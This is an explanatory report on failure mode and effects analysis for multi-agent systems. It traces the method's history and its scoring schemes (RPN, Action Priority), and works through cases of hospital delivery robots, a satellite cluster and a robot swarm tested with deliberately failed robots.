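# Failure mode and effects analysis for multi-agent systems: managing hazards and handling failures

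## How failure mode and effects analysis works, and what changes when the parts are agents

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take a system one part at a time, list the ways each part could fail (its failure modes), work out how each failure would affect the whole system, and decide which failures to address first. They record the results in a table with one row for each failure mode. Makers of aircraft, spacecraft, cars and medical equipment use the method, and for most of its history the parts in the table were things like valves, pumps and circuits.

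The parts can also be agents, which are units of software or robots that sense, decide and act with some independence. In a multi-agent system, such as a fleet of warehouse robots or a group of language-model programs that share out a task, the system's behaviour results from several agents interacting. A table designed for parts like valves is less well suited to agents, because the effect of one agent's failure depends on what the other agents do next. Unlike a valve, however, an agent can use the table itself while the system runs.

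### Where the method came from

Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that published accounts disagree about who invented FMEA and when. The US armed forces issued a written procedure, MIL-P-1629, on 9 November 1949, and Barsalou counts from that year. Some accounts credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, though Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide from a US Defense Department information centre, credits NASA, but MIL-P-1629 is nine years older than the agency. Accounts that start in the late 1950s or early 1960s probably refer to when the method came into real use, first in weapons programmes and then in spaceflight.

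The 1949 procedure seems to have had few readers. For *A Study of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, written for the US Air Force, Potts (1977) searched the abstracts of more than 600 articles and papers and found only one that explained how to construct an FMEA. Yet the Air Force required the analysis on every major purchase. Potts reported that no military standard described it, although the Navy had issued one for ships in 1974, so even the services were missing each other's documents. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) provided a common text. The Department cancelled it in 1998 without a replacement, but contractors still use it.

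### The procedure, with one row filled in

Suppose a hospital has two delivery robots, A and B, and a dispatcher, a program that sends them jobs by radio. Following the 1980 procedure, the engineers first define the system by stating what each part does in each phase of work and what counts as a failure. They then draw a block diagram of which part depends on which. They can either list physical items (radio, motor, battery) and work upward, or list functions (hand out jobs, carry trays, stop on command) and work downward from the whole system. The Department meant the functional approach for cases where engineers cannot yet identify the hardware, or where the design is so complex that they must start at the top. Agents usually call for it too, because the fault is often in a message or a decision, not a physical component.

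Next come the failure modes. To keep analysts from listing only the failures that spring to mind, the Department of Defense gave them a minimum set of conditions to try on every function. Does it operate too early, fail to operate when due, operate intermittently, fail to stop when due, lose its output, or deliver a degraded output? Applied to the dispatcher, these questions turn up jobs that it sends twice, sends late, garbles or never sends. (Guidewords for agent roles, which the satellite case takes up, serve the same purpose.)

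A failure mode differs from its cause. In the Reliability Analysis Center's example, a transistor's failure mode is an open circuit, which an observer can measure from outside, and the cause is a crack in the silicon. For each mode, engineers list the probable causes, then the effects on the item itself, the next level up, and the whole system. They rate severity by the worst outcome that could follow. The 1980 standard has four categories, from catastrophic (death, or loss of the aircraft or ship) down to minor (an unscheduled repair). The engineers also note how anyone would detect the failure and what already compensates for it, propose a remedy, and record the problems that no redesign could remove.

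The table below shows two rows for the dispatcher, laid out as columns to fit the page. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. A high detection score means existing checks would probably miss the failure.

| Column | Lost job | Lost stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Send a robot its next job | Order a robot to stop |
| Failure mode | The message never leaves the dispatcher | The message never leaves the dispatcher |
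| Cause | The message queue overflows at mealtimes | The message queue overflows at mealtimes |
| Local effect | The dispatcher's list shows A at work | The dispatcher's list shows A at a halt |
| Next level | A stays parked | A keeps driving |
| System effect | A meal arrives late | A enters a closed corridor and may hit a patient |
| Severity | 3 | 9 |
| Occurrence | 6 | 2 |
| Detection | 3 | 3 |
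| Remedy | A confirms each job; the dispatcher resends after ten seconds of silence | Fit A with a sensor that stops it at any obstacle |

The two rows have the same failure mode and cause. Only the meaning of the message differs, and that changes everything from the local effect down. Knowing that a valve is stuck shut is almost enough to predict what happens next. When an agent's message is lost, the analyst can predict very little without knowing what the message was for and what state the receiver was in.

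The remedies need analysis as well. Suppose A receives its job and sends a confirmation, but the confirmation gets lost. The dispatcher resends the job several times, hears nothing, and gives it to B, so two robots go to collect the same tray. The remedy created this failure, which needs its own row in the FMEA. The analysis therefore has to change along with the design, but often it does not. In its foreword to the 1980 standard, the Department of Defense conceded that these analyses had done little to improve designs, and it blamed analysts for working too late and in isolation from the designers. Three years earlier, Potts had similarly complained that the Air Force's way of doing FMEA needed a well-developed design, by which time changes were expensive.

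### Ranking the failures

A real table may have hundreds of rows, and engineers need to know where to start. One answer is a criticality analysis, which ranks each failure mode by severity and probability together. An FMEA with this step added is a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). Where data exist, the Reliability Analysis Center computes a criticality number for each failure mode:

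C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, α the share of its failures that take this form, β the probability that such a failure ends the mission, and t the operating time. The guide's transistor fails 0.12345 times per million hours, and 57% of those failures are excessive leakage, which makes about 0.07 leakage failures per million hours. If half of them would end the mission and the mission lasts 1,000 hours, C is roughly 35 lost missions per million.

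Without failure rates, analysts judge which of five levels of likelihood applies, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". The Center pointed out that the military standard defines these levels as fractions of an item's overall probability of failure, which nobody knows when rates are missing.

Most agents have to be analyzed without failure rates. No parts handbook lists a dispatcher program, and such a program may not fail at a steady average rate, so the queue in the example may work perfectly all night and overflow every lunchtime. The Department of Defense left software out of its standard.

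The car industry adopted a simpler method, the risk priority number (RPN). *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) describes how a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability of occurrence and likelihood of detection, then multiplies the three scores. The result ranges from 1 to 1000, and the team treats a higher number as a higher risk.

The two rows have the same RPN. The lost stop order scores 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 and the lost job scores 3 × 6 × 3 = 54, even though the first may kill a patient and the second makes a meal late. If the lost job were slightly harder to detect, with a detection score of 4 instead of 3, its RPN would rise to 72 and it would rank first.

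Multiplying the scores is a problem because they only show order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three such scores has no definite meaning. The scale also has large gaps, since only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1000 can occur, and the next value below 1000 is 900. Different combinations of scores can also give the same product, and fifteen of them give 54. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* acknowledges that the method is easy to apply and well documented, but finds it "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

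In June 2019 the US Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that dropped the RPN. They wrote it partly because suppliers to both European and North American carmakers had been rating failures on two different sets of tables, a practice described in VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a white paper whose text predates the handbook. The new procedure has seven steps, which are planning, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation. In the risk analysis, the team still gives three scores but uses a table to convert the combination into an Action Priority of High, Medium or Low. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection.

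Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic (2021), in *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management*, reproduce the table and explain what each grade requires. At High, the team must find an action that improves its controls or document why the current controls are adequate. At Medium it should do so, and at Low it could. They stress that the grade ranks the need for action, not the risk itself. They also describe the practice the table was meant to end, which was giving the same weight to every failure with an RPN above some threshold, such as 100.

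For the dispatcher, the table rates a lost stop order (scores of 9, 4 and 3) High and a lost job (3, 6 and 6) Low, although both have an RPN of 108. This is an improvement, but the table rates both failures in the original pair Low, because it gives low priority to a failure that is rare and easy to detect even when it can kill. The older method was stricter about such failures. Quality Digest (2020) notes that it required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the RPN. A team that adopts the new table might do well to keep that rule.

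SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another car-industry standard, also introduced Action Priority. Outside the car industry, the choice of method depends on the industry and the customer. Reliamag's *How to Prioritize Failure Modes When the Fix Is Out of Reach* notes that IEC 60812, a 2018 international standard, offers a criticality matrix as one alternative to the RPN. Some recent work on agents therefore still uses the RPN and is subject to its flaws.

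### One failure at a time, and how fault trees combine them

In FMEA, the analyst supposes that one thing has failed and works forward to its effects. Under the 1980 standard, analysts treat each failure as the only one in the system while tracing its effects, largely because the number of combinations grows so quickly. A system with 200 failure modes needs 200 rows, but it has 19,900 pairs of failures and more than 1.3 million triples.

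The Department of Defense did allow for exceptions. An undetectable failure may remain in the system until a second one occurs, so the analyst must also consider what the two would do together. For backup equipment, the analyst must also assume the failure that brings it into use. Robot B is a backup, so if its radio fails while it stands idle, there is no visible effect until robot A breaks down.

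Analysts commonly add another ground rule, that every input to the part under study is present and correct. This excludes few failures when the part is a pump with a steady power supply. But an agent's inputs are largely the outputs of other agents, so the rule excludes much of what can go wrong between them.

Analyzing combinations of failures requires a different tool and more precise terms. A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in a part, such as a message queue that is too small. An error is the wrong internal state that a fault can produce, such as the dispatcher's list showing A at work when A has no job. A failure occurs when a part or system stops delivering what it should, such as when the meal does not arrive. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a robot moving at speed along a corridor with a patient in it. The same event can have different names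 at different levels, because the failure of a small part is a fault in the larger part that contains it.

A fault tree starts from the hazard or the accident and works backward to the combinations of events that could cause it. H. A. Watson devised the method at Bell Laboratories in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and joins it to its causes through gates. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur.

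Suppose the hospital has fitted the obstacle sensors. In the FMEA, both remaining failures now look tolerable, because either the sensor or the stop order can stop the robot when the other fails. The fault tree combines the two failures. A collision happens only if the stop order has no effect AND the sensor misses the patient. The stop order has no effect if the dispatcher's queue drops it OR the robot's receiver has failed. Suppose these have probabilities of 0.004 and 0.006 on any given occasion. The chance that at least one happens is approximately their sum, 0.01. If the sensor also misses the patient once in a hundred times, and the two failures are independent, the chance of a collision is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

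Independence is a large assumption. If the receiver and the sensor draw on the same battery, a drop in voltage can disable both at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together for one shared reason. If the voltage drop has a probability of one in a thousand, the chance of a collision rises about elevenfold, and the shared battery accounts for nearly all of the new total. Agents can also fail together, because robots in one fleet tend to run the same software and so have the same bugs.

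The two methods partly complement each other. A fault tree explains only an event that somebody has already thought to put at the top, whereas an FMEA can reveal effects that nobody was looking for, and its rows supply the events at the bottom of the tree. Both start from a failure, so they miss hazards that arise while every part works as designed. The later quarry and factory cases cover these hazards.

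### Software that manages its own failures

So far, engineers have done all the work in advance. A self-managing system instead detects, diagnoses and corrects faults while it runs. IBM proposed self-managing software in 2001 because computer systems were becoming too complex for human administrators, and in 2003 it described the loop that most such designs follow. Schneider, Barker and Dobson (2014), in *A survey of self-healing systems frameworks*, summarise the loop as monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with all four steps using a shared store of knowledge.

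In the hospital, the loop might run as follows. The dispatcher monitors the robots' position reports, analyses them and finds that A has not moved for a minute since its last job. The cause could be a lost message, a flat battery or a jammed wheel, so the dispatcher asks A for its status. A answers that it has no job, so the dispatcher concludes that the message was lost. It plans to send the job again, and to give it to B if A does not reply. It then executes the plan and goes back to monitoring, partly to see whether the remedy worked.

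The knowledge in this loop looks a lot like an FMEA. Each row pairs a failure mode with its symptoms, its effects and a remedy, and an engineer can turn it into a rule for what to do when those symptoms appear. Schneider and colleagues describe agents that run on such if–then rules as reflex agents, and contrast them with agents that choose an action by its expected results. Rules are easier to check in advance, but they don't cover failures that are missing from the table. The 2019 car handbook moved some way toward this use of the table. AIAG (2019) listed among its changes a supplementary FMEA for "Monitoring and System Response", in which the team studies how a product detects and responds to faults in use.

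Someone also has to decide which agents monitor the others. In a top-down arrangement, a central node monitors and corrects the rest. Schneider and colleagues found this useful for predictable recovery but slow to set up, because it often needs a lot of configuration and training first. In a bottom-up arrangement, neighbouring agents monitor one another. For the two robots, the top-down arrangement leaves the dispatcher in charge of diagnosing faults that may well be its own.

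Schneider and colleagues considered recovery harder than detection, and wrote in 2014 that no system was yet fully autonomous. They counted it as a success when a system recognised a problem it could not fix and passed it to a person. Their survey concerned servers, which can be restarted with rarely any harm to people. Recovery is riskier for moving machines, because a robot that restarts halfway through a doorway is itself a hazard.

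### Three ways to combine FMEA and agents

In the oldest use, engineers analyse the agents before they run, much as they would analyse a pump, and change the design according to what they find. Success depends on whether the table lists the failures that later happen, which an experiment can test.

Engineers can also give the agents the results of the analysis, as rules or as a model of symptoms and causes, so that the agents can recognise and handle faults during operation. If the analysis missed a fault, an agent that encounters it must improvise, call for help or do nothing.

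Agents can also carry out the analysis themselves, listing failure modes, tracing their effects and proposing remedies. This could spare people slow, tedious work and keep the table up to date as the system changes. But the analyst is then another agent that can fail, and if it overlooks a failure mode, the table will have no blank row to alert a reviewer to the omission.

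## A satellite cluster: failure tables built role by role

To analyse agents before they run, engineers must first decide what to list in the first column of the table. An agent has no parts as obvious as a pump's seals and bearings. In *Bi-Directional Safety Analysis for Product-Line, Multi-Agent Systems*, Dehlinger and Lutz (2006) started from the roles an agent can play and listed the activities and data that belong to each. They applied the method to a cluster of small satellites that cooperate on a mission and must avoid colliding.

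They based the example loosely on TechSat21, a proposed US mission whose satellites would each have weighed less than 100 kilograms. *A Product-Line Approach to Promote Asset Reuse in Multi-Agent Systems* (2006), by the same two researchers, outlines the mission. Satellites would join the cluster in several phases, and later arrivals might have new functions and lack some of the old ones. The mission was due to launch in January 2006, but its backers cancelled it in late 2003, and much of the software went to another mission.

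### Describing a role

Dehlinger and Lutz used Gaia, an established method for designing multi-agent systems. Designers define the system's roles and describe each one under four headings. The example role is the Cluster Allocation Planner, which assigns satellites to positions so that fuel use stays even across the cluster. It may have to rearrange the cluster when a satellite joins or fails.

| Heading | What it covers | Examples from the planner role |
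|---|---|---|
| Protocols | How the role interacts with other agents | Order another satellite to move |
| Activities | Work the agent can do without interacting | Move to a new position |
| Permissions | Information the role may read, change or create | Read and change its own position; create the list of new positions |
| Responsibilities | What the role must achieve (liveness) and what it must always maintain (safety) | Even out fuel use; prevent collisions while the cluster rearranges |

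The safety responsibility "prevent collisions" is only a goal, and a programmer can't tell from it what might cause a collision. Dehlinger and Lutz pointed out that Gaia has no structured way to discover safety requirements or to check that the existing ones are enough, so they added a software FMECA.

### One analysis for many similar satellites

Engineers could fill in a separate table for every satellite, but most of the rows would be the same. Dehlinger and Lutz instead treated the cluster as a product line, which is a family of products with a common core and a planned set of differences. The main difference between the satellites is how much each one can decide for itself, and the planner role has four levels of intelligence:

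- I4: the satellite receives and carries out commands.
- I3: it also plans its own actions.
- I2: it also interacts with other satellites and has partial knowledge of the cluster.
- I1: it plans for the whole cluster, with full knowledge of it.

A satellite can change level during flight. One satellite might plan for the cluster at I1 while several others run at I3, ready to take over if the first fails.

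At every level, the planner must be able to receive commands, read and change its position and velocity increment, and move to a new position. Only some levels also let it request bids from other satellites or order them to move. Designers write each level's requirements once, then state which levels a given satellite can use. In the example by Dehlinger and Lutz, satellites 2, 3 and 8 to 10 share a short document that limits them to I3 and I4. The designers left out the higher levels to make room for scientific instruments.

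Every satellite must be able to move, so one analysis of the move can serve the whole cluster, with some checking. One effect in the published table is an incorrect list of new positions. Only a satellite at I1 creates that list, so the effect may not apply to a satellite that only follows orders. *Bi-Directional Safety Analysis of Product Lines* (Feng and Lutz, 2005), an earlier paper on the same approach, warned that safety is a property of a single system, not of a family of systems. Engineers must therefore re-examine and complete the shared analysis for each system they build. The loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, for example, involved small changes to software reused from an earlier spacecraft.

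Changes of level also need attention. If the satellite at I1 stops communicating and another takes its place, the first might recover, leaving two satellites giving contradictory orders. The published role description lists nine protocols and activities but no handover between levels, so an analyst who went through only the listed items would not create a row for it.

### Filling in the table

The analyst applies four guidewords to each activity in a role: halt (the activity stops partway), omission (it never happens), incorrect logic (it does the wrong thing) and wrong timing (it happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order). Four more apply to each piece of data the role can read, change or create: incorrect, absent, mistimed and duplicated. All eight come from Lutz's earlier work on critical software.

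Each guideword produces a row with a local effect and a system effect. The system effect covers what happens once the other agents respond, so dangers from interaction should appear in this column. The analyst then rates criticality by the system effect, using words such as "critical", "major" and "average" instead of numbers. After that, the analyst adds any failure modes that the guidewords did not suggest.

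Dehlinger and Lutz published three rows for the activity in which a satellite moves to a new position:

| Guideword | Local effect | System effect | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The move is incomplete, so the data on position, velocity increment and new positions may be wrong for a while. This can disrupt updates to the cluster's information and calculations of velocity changes. | The satellite is not where the others expect it, which could cause a collision. | Major |
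| Omission | The satellite does not move, and the same data may be wrong, with the same consequences. | The satellite stays in its old position while others expect it in the new one, which could cause a collision. | Major |
| Wrong timing | The satellite moves at some later, unknown time. Until then the same data may be wrong. | The satellite is not in its new position at the expected time, which could cause a collision. | Critical |

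They published no row for incorrect logic, which would presumably cover a satellite that moves to the wrong place.

Lateness has a worse rating than omission, which is odd because analysts are supposed to rate criticality by the system effect, and all three rows have the same one, a possible collision. Dehlinger and Lutz gave no reason for the difference, but we can infer one. A satellite that never moves stays on a predictable path, and the rest of the cluster can plan around it once the failure is detected. A late satellite may move after the others have adjusted. Suppose satellite A fails to leave for position 2 and, to recover from the apparent omission, the planner gives position 2 to satellite B. If A then begins its delayed move, both satellites head for the same place.

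The opposite rating could also be defended, since a late satellite eventually reaches its assigned position, whereas an omitted move leaves the data wrong until something corrects it. The choice depends on how quickly the cluster detects a missing satellite and what it does next, and the table has no column for either.

As written, the procedure also leaves out a role's protocols, which agents use to give one another orders, and covers only its activities and data. If an order to move never arrives, the tables show only that the receiving satellite omitted its move. Feng and Lutz avoided this problem in their analysis of a set of automatic doors by taking their data from the messages between components, so a missing command had its own row.

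### From rows to requirements

The engineers next choose the level of criticality above which the software must handle a failure. For each row above that level, they check that the software limits the local effect and prevents the hazard. For a datum, the software could compare the value with other information to see whether it is plausible. For an activity, it could use a guard that allows the activity only under the right conditions and at the right time.

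To handle a move that stops partway, Dehlinger and Lutz proposed making the move atomic, so that it happens either completely or not at all. Programmers can often do this for a change to stored data by restoring the old values, but it is harder for a satellite, which has already used fuel and changed its path by the time the move stops. Their alternative, in which the satellite tells the others or a master satellite whether it completed the move, seems more practical. Like the delivery robots' confirmations, though, this message would need its own rows in the failure table.

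For a late move, they proposed a deadline by which the satellite must finish, but they did not specify what should happen when the deadline passes. If the satellite then cancels a move it has not yet begun, the late move becomes an omitted one, which lowers the failure from critical to major in their ratings. The satellites' clocks would also have to agree, and a wrong clock is another failure to analyse.

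### Checking the table against a fault tree

An FMECA works forward and a fault tree works backward, so each should end where the other begins. Dehlinger and Lutz compared the two in what they called bi-directional safety analysis. Every hazard in the FMECA table at or above a chosen criticality must appear at the top of a fault tree, and every basic cause at the bottom of a tree must appear in the table as a failure mode. They also looked for failure modes that the table links to a hazard but are missing from that hazard's tree.

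All the major and critical rows for the move led to a collision, a hazard for which the researchers already had a fault tree. However, the causes in that tree did not include a late move, which was the only one of the three failures that they rated critical.

They attributed the omission to a known weakness of fault trees, which represent time and order poorly. An AND gate does not show which of two events must come first or how close together they must be. A fault tree may not distinguish a satellite that moves at noon from one that moves ten minutes later. But an analyst using the guideword for wrong timing has to consider lateness for every activity.

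Feng and Lutz had earlier tried a partly automated version of the check on software for a smart home's front, bedroom and security doors. They compared the fault trees with the failure tables for a fire alarm and for a door closing behind someone. The fault trees had 48 nodes, and the tables listed 107 failure effects, many of them repeats. A program compared the keywords in each description and reported any that had no match.

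| Direction of the check | Reported mismatches | What Feng and Lutz found by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree to tables | 17 | 15 did have a counterpart in the tables |
| Tables to fault tree, timing failures excluded | 28 | Half were differences in wording; in the rest, the tables were more detailed |

Nearly two-thirds of the 45 reported mismatches were therefore false alarms, mostly because the analysts had described the same fault in different words. The tables were again more complete than the trees. Since this comparison left out timing failures, it would not have revealed an omission like the one in the satellite tree.

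### What agreement proves

Agreement in the two-way check shows that the two analyses are consistent, meaning that neither contains a relevant hazard or cause that the other lacks. Dehlinger and Lutz described the check as a way to verify that each analysis is complete, but that is too strong, because a hazard missing from both produces no mismatch.

The two analyses also have much in common from the start. The same people may write both from the same system description. Dehlinger and Lutz noted that analysts can build the fault trees independently from existing lists of hazards, but they also allowed analysts to take the hazards at the top of the trees directly from the table. If analysts do that, the hazards match automatically. Feng and Lutz used the table's guidewords to work out the causes at the bottom of their trees, which makes those more likely to match as well. The check would be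 a stronger test if separate teams did the two analyses and drew their hazards from different sources, such as accident records.

Both methods can easily miss some hazards. Suppose the planner gives two satellites valid new positions, and both set off on time and follow their orders exactly, but their paths cross. No activity has halted, gone missing or run late, so the guidewords for the move do not reveal a problem. A fault tree for collisions could include crossing paths only if an analyst thought of them.

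Feng and Lutz found a hazard of this kind in their doors. When someone walks through the front door, a sensor triggers commands to close and lock it. When the fire alarm sounds, the control software sends commands to unlock and open it. If both happen at about the same moment and the close and lock commands arrive last, the door locks during a fire, even though every component has done what its designers intended. Feng and Lutz found the problem by inspecting the design for race conditions, cases where the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. They added a requirement that the door controller ignore all other commands after a fire alarm until the alarm is off, which in turn required a way to return the controller to normal.

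Combined failures are another weak point. Feng and Lutz acknowledged that they wrote each row of their data table as if all other data were correct, which is not always realistic. If the command to open a door fails, for example, the command to unlock it has probably failed too. Their activity table covered such combinations only within a single event. For the satellites, the corresponding danger is a common-cause failure, such as a shared software bug that delays several moves at once, but the published rows cover one satellite's failure at a time.

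### The evidence so far

The satellite analysis is a worked example in which Dehlinger and Lutz showed that the method can expose an omission in a fault tree and suggest new requirements. They did not test the analysis in flight or in simulation, and the mission was cancelled, so there is no flight record to compare with the table. They also did not measure how many real failures the method would predict, or whether another team would produce the same rows and ratings. In 2006 they planned to evaluate the method on a large multi-agent system then under development.

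Dehlinger and Lutz's later work mostly concerned reuse. By the time of the satellite analysis, they had built PLFaultCAT, a tool that lets engineers prune one shared fault tree to get the tree for each member of a product line. *Evaluating the Reusability of Product-Line Software Fault Tree Analysis Assets* (Dehlinger and Lutz, 2009) assessed the tool and its shared trees on a family of spacecraft designed as a multi-agent system. Reuse saves work, but a cause missing from the shared tree will also be missing from every tree that engineers derive from it.

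The largest reported application is in Dehlinger and Lutz's *Gaia-PL* (2011), which extends the role descriptions to a proposed asteroid-prospecting mission with 160 distinct agents. They reused 36% of the requirements and spent 48% less time on design and documentation than with ordinary Gaia. These figures measure the effort of specifying the agents, not the safety of the resulting system.

Castellanos-Ardila, Punnekkat and Ali have since applied product-line ideas to groups of cooperating systems in *Constellation-level Variability Modeling for Safety Constraint Refinement in System of Systems*, combining them with a hazard analysis that covers unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. No title in Lutz's list of *Publications*, which runs to 2024, mentions a flight or simulation test of the satellite table. A simulated cluster would be enough for a first test. Researchers could delay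 some moves, block others and count the near misses, which would also show whether lateness deserves its higher rating.

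## A robot swarm: an analysis tested against real failures

Researchers in Bristol tested a swarm of small robots by making some of them fail, whereas Dehlinger and Lutz never delayed a satellite to see whether the others would hit it. In a robot swarm, many simple and usually identical robots work together without a leader, each acting only on what it can sense nearby. Swarm researchers had often called swarms robust because many robots are left when one fails. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, noted that few had backed this up with analysis, and carried out an FMEA of a swarm to see if it was true.

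They found that the worst fault was a partial failure, in which a robot loses some functions but keeps others. A robot with failed motors and a working radio could hold back the whole group. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield later deliberately caused such failures in a similar swarm and timed the effects.

### How the swarm stays together and moves

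The swarm in the FMEA must find and surround a target called the beacon. Marine robots might one day contain an oil spill this way. No robot has access to its own position or the positions of the others. Each uses a short-range radio to regularly broadcast its presence and a list of its current neighbours.

When robot A loses contact with robot B, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours still list B as a neighbour. If the count is no higher than a threshold, usually 2 or 3, A turns round on the assumption that it is leaving the swarm. Once it has more connections, it sets off in a new random direction. This rule keeps the swarm together even in open space.

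The same threshold also gets the swarm to the beacon. A robot that can see the beacon raises its threshold to infinity, so it turns back whenever it loses any neighbour. Robots that cannot see the beacon keep the low value. This difference in movement makes the swarm drift toward the beacon, although no robot has an instruction to go there.

Winfield and Nembrini counted five group behaviours that emerge from these rules:

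- The robots stay together (aggregation).
- They form a connected radio network.
- They move toward the beacon (beacon taxis).
- They avoid obstacles as a group.
- They surround the beacon (encapsulation).

The researchers had tested the rules extensively in simulation and less so on a fleet of laboratory robots.

### Six faults and five behaviours

The swarm has no central component and its robots are identical, so one list of possible faults covers every robot. Winfield and Nembrini listed six faults and worked out how each would affect each group behaviour if it occurred in one robot or a few. They called the faults "internal hazards", but in this report's terms they are failure modes.

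| Fault | Staying together | Radio network | Moving to the beacon | Avoiding obstacles | Surrounding the beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors fail | None | None | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Radio fails | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Avoidance sensors fail | None | None | None | Minor | Minor |
| Beacon sensor fails | None | None | None | None | None |
| Control system fails | Minor | Minor | Serious | Serious | Serious |
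| Everything fails | None | None | None | None | None |

Of the 30 cells, 6 are serious, 9 are minor and 15 show no effect. A robot without a radio wanders off and becomes a moving obstacle. One without avoidance sensors may bump into an obstacle or the beacon, but the other robots steer round it. A failed beacon sensor has almost no effect, because the swarm's drift comes from the contrast between two large groups of robots.

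The control system was harder to judge. Its default behaviour is to drive forward, so a robot with a control fault would most likely leave the swarm and get lost. It might instead stop or spin on the spot, which would affect the swarm in the same way as a motor failure. Winfield and Nembrini thought this unlikely but entered it in the table to be cautious, and it accounts for half of the serious cells.

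Six of the 30 cells are serious, but this fraction is not the probability of a serious failure, because motors may fail far more often than beacon sensors. The serious cells also cover all three behaviours that require the swarm to move, so a swarm could stay together with a perfect radio network and still fail at its job because it cannot reach the beacon. The table applies only when few robots are faulty, which Winfield and Nembrini took to mean fewer than 5% of the swarm. They called this limit very conservative, since their simulated swarms could tolerate more.

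### Why a dead robot does less harm than a stuck one

A robot with failed motors and a working radio keeps signalling its presence, so its neighbours still count it as a member of the swarm. When the swarm moves on and they begin to lose contact with it, the rule for staying together makes them turn back. The stuck robot anchors the swarm, at best slowing it down and at worst stopping it from reaching the beacon.

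A robot that has failed completely sends no messages. Its neighbours may turn once when it falls silent, but after that it doesn't keep them nearby, and they steer round it as they would any other obstacle. Ranking the faults by their effect on a single robot would put total failure first, but Winfield and Nembrini found it the least serious of the six for the swarm.

One possible remedy is for a robot to switch off its own radio when its motors fail, which would turn the most harmful fault into the most harmless. But the robot would have to detect the failure, and the switch would have to work.

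### A formula for the swarm's reliability

Winfield and Nembrini next estimated how the number of robots affects the swarm's chance of success. They simplified the FMEA to three states for each robot: fully working, failed motors (with probability p1) or dead (with probability p6). They counted the swarm as working if no robot had failed motors and at least one worked fully.

The chance that a particular robot does not have failed motors is 1 − p1. If the robots fail independently, the chance that none of the N robots has failed motors is (1 − p1)^N. This includes the case in which all of them are dead, which has probability p6^N and has to come off:

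R = (1 − p1)^N − p6^N

Their example uses p1 = 0.001 and p6 = 0.1.

| Robots | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.899 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 |

The first few robots make the swarm more reliable because they are unlikely to all fail at once. After that, each extra robot mostly adds another chance that one with failed motors will anchor the swarm in place. The most reliable size is between three and four robots, which is probably too few for the group behaviours to appear. Winfield and Nembrini concluded that any useful swarm is larger than its most reliable size, and that designers should try to prevent motor failures or reduce their effects.

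The formula overestimates how well a swarm copes with dead robots, because one survivor cannot behave like a swarm. It also underestimates how well a swarm copes with stuck robots, because a single stuck robot does not always stop the rest. Winfield and Nembrini knew of both problems, and had seen simulated swarms pull free of a stuck robot.

The values in the example are also doubtful. Winfield and Nembrini expected motor failure to be much rarer than total failure, yet in the same paper they also described the motor drive as probably the least reliable part of the robot. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) reviewed 13 studies of ground robots and found that control systems and effectors (the parts that carry out a robot's physical actions) were the most common sources of physical failure. If p1 were 0.01 instead of 0.001, the reliability of a hundred robots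 would drop from 0.905 to 0.366.

### Ten robots and deliberate failures

Bjerknes and Winfield ran their trials with ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots designed for teaching. Their swarm followed different rules from the one in the FMEA and did not use radio. Each robot flashes infrared light and can sense the others' flashes. If it has gone 2.5 seconds without avoiding anything, it turns toward its estimate of the centre of the swarm. Robots that can see the beacon keep slightly farther from their neighbours than robots shaded by others, and this difference moves the swarm toward the beacon. The beacon sensor registers only light or no light, so a robot cannot find the beacon's direction on its own. In the trials, the swarm needed at least five working robots.

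A stuck robot can anchor this swarm too, because unlike a dead robot it keeps flashing, and the others include it when they estimate the centre.

The researchers made one robot fail, or two at once, and measured how long the swarm took to get away, timing it until the last robot still travelling with the swarm had escaped the failed robot's influence. They ran each condition ten times. As a baseline, they used the time the swarm would need to leave a robot behind if the failure did not slow the swarm down.

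| Condition | Mean time (s) | Standard deviation (s) | Delay over baseline (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 | 174 | |
| One dead robot | 387 | 132 | 59 |
| Two dead robots | 453 | 172 | 125 |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 | 417 | 551 |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 | Not given | 951 |

Motor failures clearly slowed the swarm, and one stuck robot delayed it about nine times as long as one dead robot did. The delay from a single dead robot was so small, given how much the runs varied, that it could be due to chance. The most surprising ranking in the FMEA, that a stuck robot is worse than a dead one, therefore held even in a swarm with different rules.

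With two stuck robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs. The mean time of 1,279 seconds presumably covers only those six runs, and so would understate the harm. Even in the successful runs, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones. Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

The FMEA was less accurate about sensors. Bjerknes and Winfield had thought that a robot with failed infrared sensors might leave the swarm and get lost. In the trials, such failures slowed the swarm, but all the robots reached the beacon.

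Bjerknes and Winfield called the escape "swarm self-repair", although the robots do not repair anything and the swarm is smaller afterwards. The process is passive, unlike the loop of monitoring and diagnosis described earlier. The swarm keeps pulling toward the beacon until it breaks free, and no robot detects that another has failed.

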